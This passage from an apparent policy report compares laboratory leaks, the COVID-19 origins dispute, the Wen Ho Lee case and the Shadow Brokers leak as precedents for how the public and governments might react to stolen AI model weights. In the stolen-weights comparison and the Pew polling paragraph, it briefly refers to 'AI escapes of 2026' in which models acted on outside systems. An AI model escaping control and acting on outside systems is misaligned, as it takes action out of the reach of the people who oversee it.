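Birmingham, Pirbright and the American lapses all happened in countries where reporters could pursue the story. Officials investigated each one, and a regulator or funding body had the power to impose a change. Each also gave an organised group a reason to keep complaining: trade unions in Birmingham, farmers in Surrey, and scientists and arms control campaigners in the United States.

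Dhawan and colleagues describe two cases that show how much disclosure matters. In 1955, Cutter Laboratories in California sold polio vaccine that contained live virus, which paralysed 164 people and killed 10. The authorities withdrew the vaccine, and the affair damaged public confidence in vaccination and helped the rival oral vaccine replace the injected type. Wyeth's vaccine, which was of the same type as Cutter's, caused 37 cases of polio, but the report on them stayed confidential. Cutter's failure was much larger, so secrecy may not fully explain the difference in public reaction, but 37 cases of polio would certainly have been news if the report had been published.

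Sverdlovsk fits the pattern well. It had no free press, no independent inquiry and no regulator that could overrule the army, and its critics were foreign. Lanzhou fits less neatly, because a regulator acted and victims received compensation. But there was no independent inquiry and no organised group able to demand more than the authorities offered, so the affair ended with those payments.

The SARS escape in Taipei suggests that critics may matter more than the other conditions. Taiwan had a free press and the WHO investigated the laboratory, yet the case has had little attention outside the specialist literature. But the infected scientist did not pass the disease to anyone, which may also explain the lack of attention, and seven famous episodes are too few to separate the possible causes. Escapes that met all these conditions and were still forgotten would also be less likely to appear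 on any list.

Casualties still make a difference. A contaminated bench in Birmingham probably would not have led to a prosecution if Parker had not died. People could also learn her name, age and job, while the public knew those who tested positive in Lanzhou only as a number.

### Where the comparison with stolen weights fails

A pathogen can infect bystanders as soon as it escapes, while a stolen file does nothing until somebody uses it. The AI escapes of 2026 are closer to a laboratory leak, because the models acted on outside systems. The laboratories in these cases had no thief to blame, but after a theft of weights the public would have to divide the blame between the thief and the lab.

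Infections also leave evidence. A doctor may notice something unusual in a patient, and scientists can compare the germ with known laboratory strains, which is how they traced the Pirbright virus. Autopsy evidence that the KGB failed to remove from Sverdlovsk later confirmed that the victims had inhaled the spores. Stolen model weights make nobody ill, and the lab they were copied from may hold the only record of the theft.

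Health officials can contain an outbreak by vaccinating contacts, quarantining travellers and culling herds, and after a few weeks without new cases the danger has passed. After a theft of model weights, nobody could declare the danger over. The public might lose interest while the danger remained, and the scandal might return when someone used the model to do harm.

The remedies differ as well. Laboratories could give up their smallpox with little loss once the disease had been eradicated, and the 2014 pause affected a small field that depended on public money. An AI company earns its income from the weights it would have to protect, so a demand to delete them or stop building better ones would meet far more resistance. Critics could more easily ask for inspections and minimum security standards, much like the changes after Pirbright.

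The 2014 lapses are the closest case here to a theft without victims. But people already feared the pathogens involved, anthrax and smallpox, so the CDC did not have to explain why a forgotten vial of smallpox was alarming. After a theft of model weights, officials would first have to persuade people that the weights were dangerous, and many would suspect the lab of exaggerating its product's power.

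## The dispute over a laboratory origin of COVID-19

Investigators traced a smallpox outbreak to a laboratory in Birmingham and a foot-and-mouth outbreak to the Pirbright site, but nobody has established the origin of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. It may have passed to people from an animal or escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, the Chinese city where doctors recorded the first cases. If it did escape, that was the most harmful laboratory failure in history. The Republican senator Rand Paul, who leads a Senate inquiry into the question, put the death toll at one million Americans and cited estimates of up to 15 million people worldwide.

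### Dismissal and reopening

On 1 February 2020 Anthony Fauci, then head of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, discussed the origin of the virus with prominent scientists on a conference call. He wrote in his notes that "there was not total agreement". In later entries quoted in Michigan Public's *Rand Paul released Fauci's pandemic-era 'diary'* (2026), he was "almost certain that the virus evolved naturally" but kept an open mind, and noted that two possible explanations need not be equally probable.

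Scientists sounded more certain in public. That February, 27 of them signed a statement in *The Lancet* condemning "conspiracy theories" about an unnatural origin. Its organiser ran EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit that had passed American research money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In March five scientists published "The Proximal Origin of SARS-CoV-2", which concluded that no laboratory scenario was plausible. Congress later released messages showing that some of them had been less sure in private. Members of the group have stood by the paper. In *COVID conspiracies are threatening efforts to prepare for the next pandemic* (University of Sydney, 2025), they blame "false balance" in news reports for fuelling conspiracy theories.

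The politicians who blamed the laboratory were no more cautious. In the spring of 2020, President Trump and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said they had seen strong evidence that the virus came from there, but they did not publish any.

The question reopened in 2021. Experts from the World Health Organization (WHO) and China visited Wuhan in January and February and reported in March that a laboratory incident was "extremely unlikely". The WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, thought it was too early to rule one out. In May, 18 scientists wrote to the journal *Science* that both explanations remained viable and deserved a proper investigation. Later that month President Biden gave the intelligence agencies 90 days to look again, and Facebook stopped removing posts claiming that the virus was man-made.

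### Evidence for each explanation

The case for a natural origin centres on the Huanan market in Wuhan, which sold live wild animals. Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026) describes two 2022 studies that mapped the earliest known cases and found them clustered around the market. The researchers argue that if the outbreak had started at the laboratory, cases would have spread out from there. Michael Worobey, an evolutionary biologist who had signed the letter to *Science*, worked on these studies and became convinced of a natural origin. He put the likelihood that the virus came from a laboratory and still produced this pattern at "1 in 10,000". A 2024 study found that the virus and animals able to catch it had been in the same small part of the market. The SARS virus set a precedent when it reached people through the wildlife trade in 2002.

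None of these studies found an infected animal. Officials closed the market on 1 January 2020, before anyone had tested the species there most suspected of carrying the virus. Sick traders could have left the virus beside traces of an animal that never had it. Critics add that the map depends on Chinese records, and that doctors at first looked for patients with a connection to the market. Worobey and colleagues answer that even the patients with no known connection lived unusually close to the market.

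The case for a laboratory incident starts with geography. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had one of the world's largest collections of bat coronaviruses, while the closest known wild relatives of SARS-CoV-2 live in bats more than 1,000 kilometres away. In May 2020, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, assessed whether the institute could have produced such a virus. They listed its access to a closely related virus, its technique for modifying coronaviruses, and its experiments with the receptor through which SARS-CoV-2 enters human cells. According to *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe*, by U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group that has long pursued the laboratory theory, the analysts did not conclude that anyone had engineered or leaked the virus. In 2018, EcoHealth Alliance and the institute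 had proposed inserting into bat viruses a feature similar to one that helps SARS-CoV-2 infect people. The American military's research agency rejected the proposal, and nobody has shown that the work went ahead.

This theory also has a gap, because nobody has shown that the institute held SARS-CoV-2 or a virus close enough to turn into it. The institute is known to have had a related virus, but that virus differs from SARS-CoV-2 in about 4 per cent of its genome, a difference that would take decades to evolve. For the theory to be true, the institute must have had another virus that it never disclosed.

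The WHO's Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO), a panel of 27 experts, reported in June 2025 after more than three years' work. According to WHO (2025), the weight of available evidence suggests that the virus spread from bats to people, either directly or through another animal. China had not handed over hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals on sale or information about safety in Wuhan's laboratories. Without this information, the panel called the origin "inconclusive". A natural origin is therefore the best-supported explanation, but investigators have never been able to test the laboratory hypothesis properly. Michigan Public found that virologists who study the question were much less divided than the intelligence agencies.

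### The intelligence agencies

In August 2021, four American intelligence agencies and the National Intelligence Council favoured a natural origin with low confidence. The FBI favoured a laboratory incident with moderate confidence, and three agencies could not decide. In early 2023, the Department of Energy also came to favour a laboratory incident, with low confidence.

The CIA did the same on 25 January 2025. It had no new intelligence, and Fortune (2025) reported that the Biden administration had asked for the review. But John Ratcliffe, who had favoured the laboratory theory for years and had become Trump's CIA director two days earlier, decided to publish it. Low confidence meant that the intelligence was inconclusive, and Spectrum News 13 (2025) quoted the agency's statement that both scenarios "remain plausible". Headlines about the CIA blaming a Chinese laboratory could easily omit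 those qualifications.

A later memo from the intelligence director's office recorded that two agencies had changed their confidence in some judgments "because of new reporting". According to U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*, the government blacked out the names of both agencies and the reasons, so readers cannot tell what changed or in which direction.

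The White House went much further than the agencies, making a low-confidence judgment the official account of the pandemic. In 2025 it took down some government websites with information about COVID-19 and replaced them with its page *Lab Leak* (2025), which is subtitled "The True Origins of Covid-19" and attacks the "Proximal Origin" paper.

### The hearings of 2026

More than six years after the first cases, the argument in Washington was mainly about Fauci. In May 2026 a CIA whistleblower testified that Fauci had improperly influenced intelligence analysts to play down a laboratory accident. On 18 June, shortly after a congressional deadline, the intelligence director, Tulsi Gabbard, published documents that included the Livermore assessment. The accompanying ODNI statement, *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*, accused Fauci of suppressing the truth and lying to Congress.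 Its title also presented a laboratory origin as proven, which the Livermore analysts had not done.

Fauci appeared before Paul's committee on 29 July. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Rand Paul* (Paul, 2026), the senator accused Fauci of promoting a natural origin in public while privately "aware of a mountain of evidence" for a laboratory origin. The diary that Paul had released only partly supports this. It confirms that the experts disagreed at first, but the later entries match what Fauci said in public. The virologist Felicia Goodrum considered the early doubts normal scientific questions.

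Fauci declined to answer more than 100 times, citing the constitutional protection against self-incrimination, and on 6 August the committee voted to hold him in contempt of Congress. Neil Harrison and Jeffrey Sachs want the files opened, but in *Open the Files* (2026) they warned against treating silence as proof of guilt. They proposed an inquiry that could compel testimony and would be independent of the agencies whose conduct is in question. Such an inquiry would have been much easier to trust in 2020. By 2026 both parties had spent years defending their versions of events, and China still held most of the missing evidence.

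### What Americans believed

Pollsters asked about the origin of the virus from the beginning of the pandemic, but their questions differed. In March 2020, Pew Research Center asked people to choose between a natural origin and creation in a laboratory (*Nearly three-in-ten Americans believe COVID-19 was made in a lab*, 2020). The Economist/YouGov poll asked whether it was true that the virus originated in a laboratory in China, and YouGov (2023) compares the early answers. A poll by Politico and Harvard, reported in The Week's *Poll*, offered a laboratory and an infected animal as possible origins.

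| Poll | Belief | All | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, March 2020 | Most likely created in a laboratory | 29% | 37% | 21% |
| YouGov, May 2020 | True that it originated in a Chinese laboratory | 54% | not given | not given |
| YouGov, May–June 2021 | The same, definitely or probably true | 59% | not given | not given |
| Politico–Harvard, mid-2021 | Came from a laboratory | 52% | 59% | 52% |
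| YouGov, March 2023 | Definitely or probably true | 66% | 85% | 53% |
| YouGov, May 2025 | Definitely or probably true | 58% | 81% | 41% |

Differences between the Pew and YouGov questions probably explain at least part of the near doubling in measured belief in a laboratory origin in the spring of 2020. Pew's respondents could say that someone had created the virus intentionally or by accident, but not that a natural virus had leaked. YouGov asked about a statement that covered both ideas, and people tend to agree with a statement that a pollster reads out.

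Belief in a laboratory origin was never confined to Republicans, and for a time it was close to a consensus. Robert Blendon, who designed the Politico–Harvard poll, called the small gap between the parties "unique". The Washington Times (2023) credited the FBI and the Department of Energy with persuading the public, citing Tipp Insights polling in which belief rose from 44 per cent in May 2021 to 52 per cent in March 2023. But YouGov had found similar support before the department's change of view became known, so the news may only have confirmed what most people already thought.

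The parties moved apart after 2023, as belief in a laboratory origin fell over two years by 12 points among Democrats and four among Republicans. During that time, the CIA changed its view and the White House published its page. If official endorsement persuaded people on its merits, belief among Democrats should have risen. The most likely explanation is that Trump's support for the theory put Democrats off it, though two polls cannot prove this. Independents were between the two parties in May 2025, with 51 per cent believing the theory, according to Mahoning Matters.

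The parties also disagreed about what China had done. In March 2023, two-thirds of Republicans believed that the virus had been released on purpose, against 35 per cent of Democrats. Neither side of the expert debate supported this view, and the intelligence agencies had rejected the idea that the virus was a biological weapon. People who suspect a deliberate attack have more reason to want China punished, and Republicans favoured punishment more than Democrats did throughout the pandemic. Republicans' trust in scientists also fell much further than Democrats'. In May 2025, 87 per cent of Democrats and 38 per cent of Republicans considered the COVID-19 vaccines safe, though the dispute over the virus's origin is only one of many possible reasons for this gap.

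Distrust of officials was more bipartisan. In a 2025 YouGov poll, only 6 per cent of Americans had a great deal of trust in what the government said about the virus's origins, and the parties barely differed. In May 2026 Rasmussen Reports found that 78 per cent of Republicans and 53 per cent of Democrats thought it at least somewhat likely that American officials had helped to cover up China's role. The overall figure was 63 per cent, down slightly from 66 per cent three years earlier.

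The hearing did Fauci only modest damage. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that confidence in him as a source of health information fell from 55 per cent in April to 50 per cent in August, after more than a year with no significant change. The August survey came just after a Senate committee voted to hold him in contempt.

### Why the dispute never closed

People judged the laboratory theory partly by who was promoting it. Blendon noted that conservative media had covered it more and that Trump had taken it up. Many scientists and journalists treated it as one of Trump's claims, which made it harder to separate the theory of an ordinary accident, like the SARS escapes of 2003 and 2004, from the theory of a biological weapon. When the laboratory theory became respectable in 2021, those who had dismissed every version of it looked careless or dishonest.

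Missing records left both explanations open. No infected animal was found, which could be a sign of a laboratory accident or the result of clearing the market too soon. China's refusal to release records might mean that it had something to hide about a laboratory or its wildlife trade, or that it habitually refuses such requests. Western governments were also secretive. CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring* reports Tedros's complaint that neither the WHO nor its panel had seen other governments' intelligence reports or the data behind them.

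Experts' overconfidence in 2020 made it look as if they were covering something up. If they had said in public what Fauci wrote in private, that a natural origin was much more likely but a leak was possible, there would have been nothing in the diary to expose. They had some reason to be firm, because rumours that the virus was a weapon were spreading and scientists in Wuhan were receiving abuse. But their denials went further than the evidence, so each later disclosure looked like an admission.

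Blaming a rival state also made compromise harder. When Australia called for an independent inquiry in April 2020, China responded by restricting Australian exports. American politicians could attack China without proof, since Beijing would never release the records that might show they were wrong.

### New rules for risky research

Both American parties tightened the rules on gain-of-function research after the pandemic, though most of the changes came late.

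| Date | Change | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | The Biden administration extends special reviews to more experiments | Trump tells officials to revise or replace it the day before it is due to start |
| May 2025 | Trump orders an end to federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research | The new policy misses its 120-day deadline |
| July 2026 | The White House publishes that policy | Due to take effect in mid-November |
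| August 2026 | The National Institutes of Health (NIH) drafts new safety rules for laboratories | Public comment closed in October |

The 2024 rules grew out of the pandemic and concern about American-funded work in Wuhan, according to University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime critic of the government's approach, gave them an A minus in Zimmer and Mueller (2024) but regretted that the public would not get detailed information about the experiments. Research institutions had prepared to apply the rules from 6 May 2025. On 5 May, Trump ordered officials to revise or replace them, according to Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

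The White House's fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), promises to protect Americans from accidents like those that "likely caused COVID-19 and the 1977 Russian flu". Specialists still disagree about the origins of both. Reason (2025) reported that the NIH, the main American funder of this work, stopped considering new grants for dangerous gain-of-function research two days after the order. The full policy did not follow until 28 July 2026, the day before Fauci's hearing.

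This policy bans federal funding for research that "could result in significant negative societal consequences" through any of seven outcomes. These, listed in Cobb's (2026) *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, include making a germ spread more easily, helping it resist vaccines and recreating an extinct one. Scientists and their institutions must attest that their work does not meet the definition, and one board will review doubtful projects for every federal agency. The policy also prohibits collaboration on covered research with foreign entities of concern. Privately funded research is exempt for now, but a working group will consider it, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

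The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) objected that the policy's definitions are broad, its penalties high and its line between dangerous and potentially dangerous research unclear. Lipsitch, who supports tighter controls, thought the policy could prove anything from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The agencies that fund the research will set up the review board, although its name includes the word "independent". *Reason* pointed out that oversight from outside the funding department would need an act of Congress.

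The NIH's draft safety rules may matter more for everyday accidents. NIH's current guidelines, first issued nearly 50 years ago, cover work with engineered genetic material, and its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes extending them to all biological hazards. The existing guidelines already require laboratories in the two highest safety classes to report even a potential exposure immediately, and the public can request the reports, but California's AI law doesn't require a company to report stolen weights until somebody is hurt.

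Reforms based on one account of how the pandemic began can weaken protection against the other kind of outbreak. SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the NIH revived a research network that studies emerging diseases but banned it from looking for new viruses in wildlife, which researchers said was at odds with its purpose. Supporters of the ban can argue that collecting wild viruses may itself cause an outbreak. But if SARS-CoV-2 came from an animal, this was the wrong work to stop. Goodrum said the country was less prepared for a pandemic than in 2019, and blamed both funding cuts and the quarrel over origins.

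### A catastrophe and a slow reform

Soares's 2022 argument that governments had failed to ban gain-of-function research even after a pandemic is out of date, because the US government has since ended funding for the most dangerous kind. This change didn't depend entirely on who won the 2024 election, since Biden's milder rules would presumably have taken effect in May 2025 if the Democrats had kept the White House.

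Still, the reform gives only limited support to the idea that disasters produce good policy. The first new rules took more than four years and never came into force. The ban took more than six years, leaves out private laboratories and rests on an executive order that another president could cancel. It also has little effect on laboratories in China, where the suspected accident would have happened, beyond cutting off American money and partners.

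The American lapses of 2014 led to a funding pause within four months, though nobody fell ill. The CDC had admitted those mistakes, and the government could act against laboratories that it ran or funded. The comparison with COVID-19 isn't entirely fair, because officials in 2020 were also busy with the pandemic. But it suggests that reform depends more on an agreed cause and a culprit the government can act against than on a high death toll. If everyone agreed that a foreign state had stolen a model, the cause would be settled, but the government might be unable to act against the culprit.

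### Suspecting China of a theft

China would be an obvious suspect if someone stole an American model, whether or not it was guilty. If a Chinese model had similar abilities, some people might find the similarity damning while others attributed it to distillation, much as people have disagreed since 2020 about the significance of the Wuhan institute's location.

The public would probably have to rely on intelligence agencies for an answer. Agencies could disagree, as they did over the virus, or publish a judgment without the evidence behind it. A new administration could release a different judgment without any new intelligence. Democrats and Republicans might each doubt an accusation first made by a president of the other party.

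Some of the evidence would be easier to get than in Wuhan. American investigators could demand the company's records, which would show how the thief got in if the company had kept good ones. Evidence of what the thief did next would remain abroad. Investigators might therefore need much longer to prove who had taken the weights than to establish that the lab had been careless.

The lab would also be tempted, as scientists were in 2020, to give a firm answer before it had one. Its staff's private doubts could later become public, as those scientists' doubts did.

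Paul's committee could not summon the scientists in Wuhan, so it summoned Fauci, whose institute had helped pay for some of their work. If a Chinese spy stole a model's weights, senators could not question the spy and would have the same reason to summon the AI lab's chief executive.

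## Nuclear secrets and stolen cyberweapons

Nuclear and intelligence breaches are the closest precedents for stolen model weights, because something dangerous went missing and nobody was injured at the time. In 1999, Congress investigated a suspected Chinese theft after newspapers reported that China might have the design of the most advanced American nuclear warhead. Committees questioned nearly everyone involved except the suspected thieves, holding 53 hearings in about a year and a half.

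The table covers five cases. The third column is a rough judgement based on the dates of hearings, reports and trials.

| Lapse | Who revealed it | How long it stayed in the news | Who lost a job | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected theft of warhead secrets, public in 1999 | Newspapers, then a House committee | About 20 months | A scientist and an assistant energy secretary | A new nuclear security agency |
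| Hard drives missing from Los Alamos, 2000 | Officials in Washington | Weeks, with a flicker in early 2001 | Nobody | New vault controls |
| Warheads flown by mistake from Minot, 2007 | Officers who spoke to a newspaper | Weeks, then again in 2008 | Four commanders, later the two heads of the Air Force | A new Air Force command |
| Break-in at the Y-12 plant, 2012 | The intruders | Months | A guard and several managers | New contractors, an outside review |
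| Release of NSA hacking tools, 2016–17 | The thieves | In bursts for over a year | No senior official | Published rules on software flaws |

### The Los Alamos affair

The W88 is a compact hydrogen bomb that American submarines carry on their missiles. In 1995 an informant gave the CIA a secret Chinese document with design information about the bomb. The FBI began investigating that September, but the press did not report the story until January 1999, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*. The Energy Department, which owns the weapons laboratories, had been slow to act on warnings. The FBI recommended tighter controls in April 1997, but a plan to carry out the president's orders did not reach the laboratories until March 1999.

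That May a House committee led by Christopher Cox, a Republican, reported that China had stolen information about seven warheads and now had designs "on a par with our own". Intelligence agencies were more cautious. They thought espionage had probably speeded up China's programme, but they could not tell whether China had blueprints, and China had not deployed any new nuclear weapons. In June a presidential panel under Warren Rudman, a former Republican senator, sided with the agencies and accused leaders in both Congress and the administration of "simplification and hyperbole".

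The affair had partisan origins. The Carnegie Endowment (1999), a think tank, noted that the committee had spent most of 1998 on a different accusation, about satellite launches, which many Republican leaders had hoped would lead to President Clinton's impeachment. The committee then heard only three witnesses on the weapons question. But its Democrats also approved the report, and according to WORLD's *Red-handed*, the Democratic senator Robert Torricelli joined Republicans in calling on the attorney general, Janet Reno, to resign. She stayed, as did the national security adviser. The first official to leave was Victor Reis, who ran the Energy Department's defence programmes. The Los Angeles Times' *Three Officials Disciplined in Spy Probe* reported that the University of California, which managed Los Alamos for the government, disciplined three people, including a former director who received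 a letter of reprimand.

About 115 investigations and reports had examined the Energy Department's security since 1979, and most of the problems remained. But nine months after the first news stories, Clinton signed a law creating the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a partly independent agency within the department. He disliked the idea so much that he told the energy secretary, Bill Richardson, to run the new agency himself. The department also introduced lie-detector tests for staff in sensitive jobs. Its counterintelligence staff grew from seven people in 1998 to about 150 in 2000, according to *Prepared Statement of Secretary of Energy Bill Richardson* (2000).

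This theft is an unusually useful case because pollsters asked the public about it. In March 1999, 68 per cent of Americans called the allegations a very serious problem, the same share as for nuclear tests in India and Pakistan, according to Pew Research Center's *Support for NATO Air Strikes with Plenty of Buts* (1999). Between March and June, the share who could name China as the accused country rose from 46 to 67 per cent, according to Pew Research Center's *It's Still Too Early for the Voters* (1999). The share following the story very closely was 19 per cent in March and 21 per cent in June. So the story had not faded after three months, and far more people knew about it than seem to have known about the AI escapes a few weeks after OpenAI's admission.

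Although the public considered the theft serious, few people thought it was the country's most important problem. In June about 2 per cent named China or the stolen secrets, according to Pew Research Center's *June 1999 News Interest Index Final Topline* (1999). That was soon after the school shooting at Columbine and during the war in Kosovo, and more people followed each of those closely. Among those following the spying story, 45 per cent saw a major threat to national security and 44 per cent a minor one. Most of the pressure for reform therefore came from Congress.

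### The prosecution of Wen Ho Lee

Investigators focused early on a single laboratory, Los Alamos, and a single suspect, Wen Ho Lee. Lee, an American citizen born in Taiwan, had worked there for 20 years and wrote computer code that simulated nuclear explosions. In November 1998 the FBI's local office wanted to investigate ten other people. Lee passed a lie-detector test in December, and in January the same office questioned whether he was the right suspect, but FBI headquarters continued to pursue him. In March agents falsely told him that he had failed the test, threatened him with execution and demanded a confession. Los Alamos fired him the next day, and his name was soon widely reported.

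The FBI then found that Lee had copied a large amount of weapons code to an insecure computer and onto portable tapes, seven of which were missing. In December 1999 prosecutors charged him with 59 crimes, 39 of which carried a possible life sentence. They did not charge him with espionage, because there was no evidence that he had given anything to anyone. He spent the next nine months in jail without bail, mostly in solitary confinement.

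The case collapsed in August 2000, when John Richter, a leading weapons expert, testified that 99 per cent of the information was publicly available, and an FBI agent admitted giving inaccurate testimony about Lee's honesty. Lee's lawyers had also discovered that the government raised the files' security classification only after firing him. On 13 September he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling defence information and went free. *Transcript of Proceedings* (U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico, 2000) records Judge James Parker telling Lee that his crime was serious, but that the executive branch had "led astray" the court when it argued for his detention. Parker apologised to him.

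Lee believed that investigators had made him a scapegoat because he was the only Asian American in the weapons design division. The courts never ruled on this claim. Parker had ordered the government to hand over many documents, and prosecutors agreed to the plea shortly before the deadline. Some compared Lee's treatment with that of John Deutch, a former CIA director who had kept about 17,000 pages of documents, some of them top secret, on insecure computers at home. Clinton pardoned Deutch in January 2001. The government's defenders replied that the two men's alleged intentions differed.

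An internal review by the prosecutor Randy Bellows found that the FBI had spent "years investigating the wrong crime". By then the bureau had widened its search to the Pentagon and its contractors, and it never publicly identified the source of the W88 information. The *New York Times*, whose reporting had helped make the affair a scandal, admitted in September 2000 that it should have examined the case against Lee more sceptically. In 2006 the government and five news organisations paid Lee about $1.6 million to settle a lawsuit over leaks to the press.

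A theft of model weights that officials blamed on China would put many innocent people in Lee's position. Frontier labs employ many researchers who were born in China or whose families came from there. The conviction of Google's Linwei Ding shows that some insiders steal, and would make early suspicion easy to defend. Reporters and senators would want a suspect's name within days, while investigators might need months to learn whether an insider was involved.

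### The missing hard drives

On 7 May 2000, as a wildfire approached Los Alamos, two scientists on a team that dealt with nuclear terrorism went to a vault to save their equipment and found two hard drives missing. The drives held details of American, French, Russian and Chinese weapons. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lost Los Alamos Hard Drives Found Behind Lab Copier*, they did not tell their superiors for 24 days, although Energy Secretary Bill Richardson required the laboratory to notify his department within eight hours.

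The public learned of the loss on 12 June, and on 16 June the drives reappeared in an area that investigators had already searched, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Los Alamos Security Scare* (2000). They were behind a photocopier. Both the loss and the delay had angered Congress, according to *Nuclear Secrets Missing at Los Alamos* (Guthrie, 2000), a Voice of America round-up of press opinion. Richardson suggested that panicked scientists had misplaced the drives and then covered it up, and he rejected Republican calls for his resignation, according to News On 6 (2000). If he was right about the scientists, this was a small-scale example of the cover-up effect, with staff hiding a mistake from their own managers.

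The scandal mostly faded after the drives were recovered. The FBI closed its investigation in January 2001 without learning who had moved them, though it found no evidence of harm to national security. The same month, the University of California received a three-year extension of its contracts for Los Alamos and another laboratory, worth more than $2 billion, according to Nextgov's *FBI ends Los Alamos investigation* (2001). Six House Democrats had demanded that the government end the Los Alamos contract. The university disciplined some workers but fired nobody, as CBS News' *Los Alamos Scientists Disciplined* reported.

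The loss of the drives revived a reform from the year before, the creation of the NNSA. Democrats who disliked the agency had blocked the confirmation of its first director, General John Gordon, for months. Two days after the news broke, the Senate confirmed him 97 to 0.

Baker and Hamilton reviewed the incident for the president in *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation* (2000). They concluded that the worst known consequence was the collapse of morale at the laboratory, and they recommended ending its "zero tolerance" policy so that staff could report lapses without fear. Similarly, if an AI lab's managers responded to a theft of weights by punishing every mistake, employees would have more reason to hide the next one.

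Los Alamos overreacted in 2004, when an inventory showed that two computer disks were missing. The director stopped work at the laboratory and suspended 19 employees over the disks, according to Physics Today's *Los Alamos Halts Work in Wake of Apparent Security Breach*. Five people eventually lost their jobs over the disks and a separate laser accident, though there were already reports that the disks had never existed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Safety and Security Breaches at Los Alamos Nuclear Lab*. Investigators later confirmed those reports. The Energy Department had decided in 2003 to open the contract to run the laboratory to competition for the first time, after a scandal over purchasing fraud and missing property, and in 2006 the University of California had to share the contract with private companies. The earlier case of the missing hard drives had harmed the university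 very little by itself, but the next scandal led to the end of its monopoly, which fits the research on focusing events.

### Minot and Y-12

On 30 August 2007 a B-52 bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Louisiana with 12 cruise missiles that were supposed to be unarmed, but six carried nuclear warheads. For about 36 hours nobody noticed that the warheads were missing from storage, and the plane stood on the tarmac at both bases without the guards that nuclear weapons require. The public learned about it a week later because officers told the *Military Times*.

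The Air Force removed four commanders and barred 65 airmen from nuclear work. Attention might have ended there if the Pentagon had not announced in March 2008 that the Air Force had sent nuclear missile parts to Taiwan by mistake. That June the defence secretary, Robert Gates, forced out the civilian head of the Air Force and its top general. He had also quarrelled with them about aircraft, so the nuclear lapses may not have been his only reason. The Air Force then put its nuclear bombers and missiles under a single new command.

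The Y-12 plant in Tennessee stores much of the country's weapons-grade uranium. In the early hours of 28 July 2012, Megan Rice, an 82-year-old nun, and two other peace activists cut through its fences, painted slogans on the uranium building and splashed it with blood. Some of the cameras were broken, and guards had become used to false alarms. The activists wanted publicity, so the plant could not have kept the break-in quiet. At a House hearing that September, a Republican congressman thanked Rice for exposing the weakness. A jury later convicted all three of sabotage, but an appeals court overturned that verdict in 2015, after they had spent two years in prison.

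The first guard on the scene lost his job, several managers left or moved, and the government replaced the companies that guarded and ran the plant. Congress also set up a panel to review the NNSA, the agency it had created after the Los Alamos affair, and in 2014 the panel reported that the reform had failed. A scandal can produce a new institution within months, but people may not find out for more than a decade whether it works.

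The Minot and Y-12 incidents were easy to understand. Most people can picture a plane carrying the wrong weapons or a nun with bolt cutters, and neither story depended on a disputed estimate of what a thief had learned. Both also ended well, since the Air Force recovered its warheads and the activists took no uranium.

### The Shadow Brokers and WannaCry

The closest parallel to stolen weights is a theft from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that intercepts foreign communications and breaks into foreign computers. In August 2016 an anonymous group called the Shadow Brokers published some of the NSA's hacking tools online and offered to sell more. The NSA still had the originals, but nobody could get the thieves' working copies back. The news excited security specialists, but most people were much more interested in the Democratic Party emails that Russian hackers had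 stolen during that year's presidential campaign.

The group published its most damaging collection in April 2017. One tool, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows that the NSA had reportedly used for years without telling the company. The agency warned Microsoft after learning that it had lost control of the tool, and Microsoft issued a patch in March, but many organisations did not install it.

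On 12 May criminals released WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread between computers by itself, locked their files and demanded payment. It reached about 150 countries within days and disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England, which cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments and sent some ambulances elsewhere. Nobody has traced a death to it. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, stopped the spread by registering a web address that the program checked before attacking.

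Most people directed their anger mainly at targets other than the NSA. In Britain, which was a month from a general election, opposition parties attacked the government over old computers and underfunding in the health service. An official audit later concluded that hospitals could have protected themselves with basic precautions. Politicians condemned the criminals, and in December the United States formally blamed North Korea. Privacy campaigners, President Putin and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, did blame the NSA. Smith compared the theft to the American military having Tomahawk missiles stolen, though Microsoft had its own reason to blame others, since the flaw was in its product.

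In late 2016, the defence secretary and the intelligence director tried to have the NSA's director, Michael Rogers, removed, partly because of security failures. He stayed until he retired in 2018. Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were. The main reform came in November 2017, when the White House published its rules for deciding whether to tell companies about flaws or keep them for spying. A bill to put a similar process into law did not pass.

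An AI lab could expect less protection from blame than the NSA had. The NSA refused to confirm that the stolen tools were its own, which gave reporters little to work with. A company facing customers, investors and senators would find it much harder to stay silent. Hospitals also shared the blame for WannaCry because they had not installed an available patch. If someone attacked a hospital with a stolen model, the lab might have no patch to offer. But the attackers would still take some of the blame, and the lab would benefit from any doubt about whether they had used the stolen model or a free one.

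### Customers who stay

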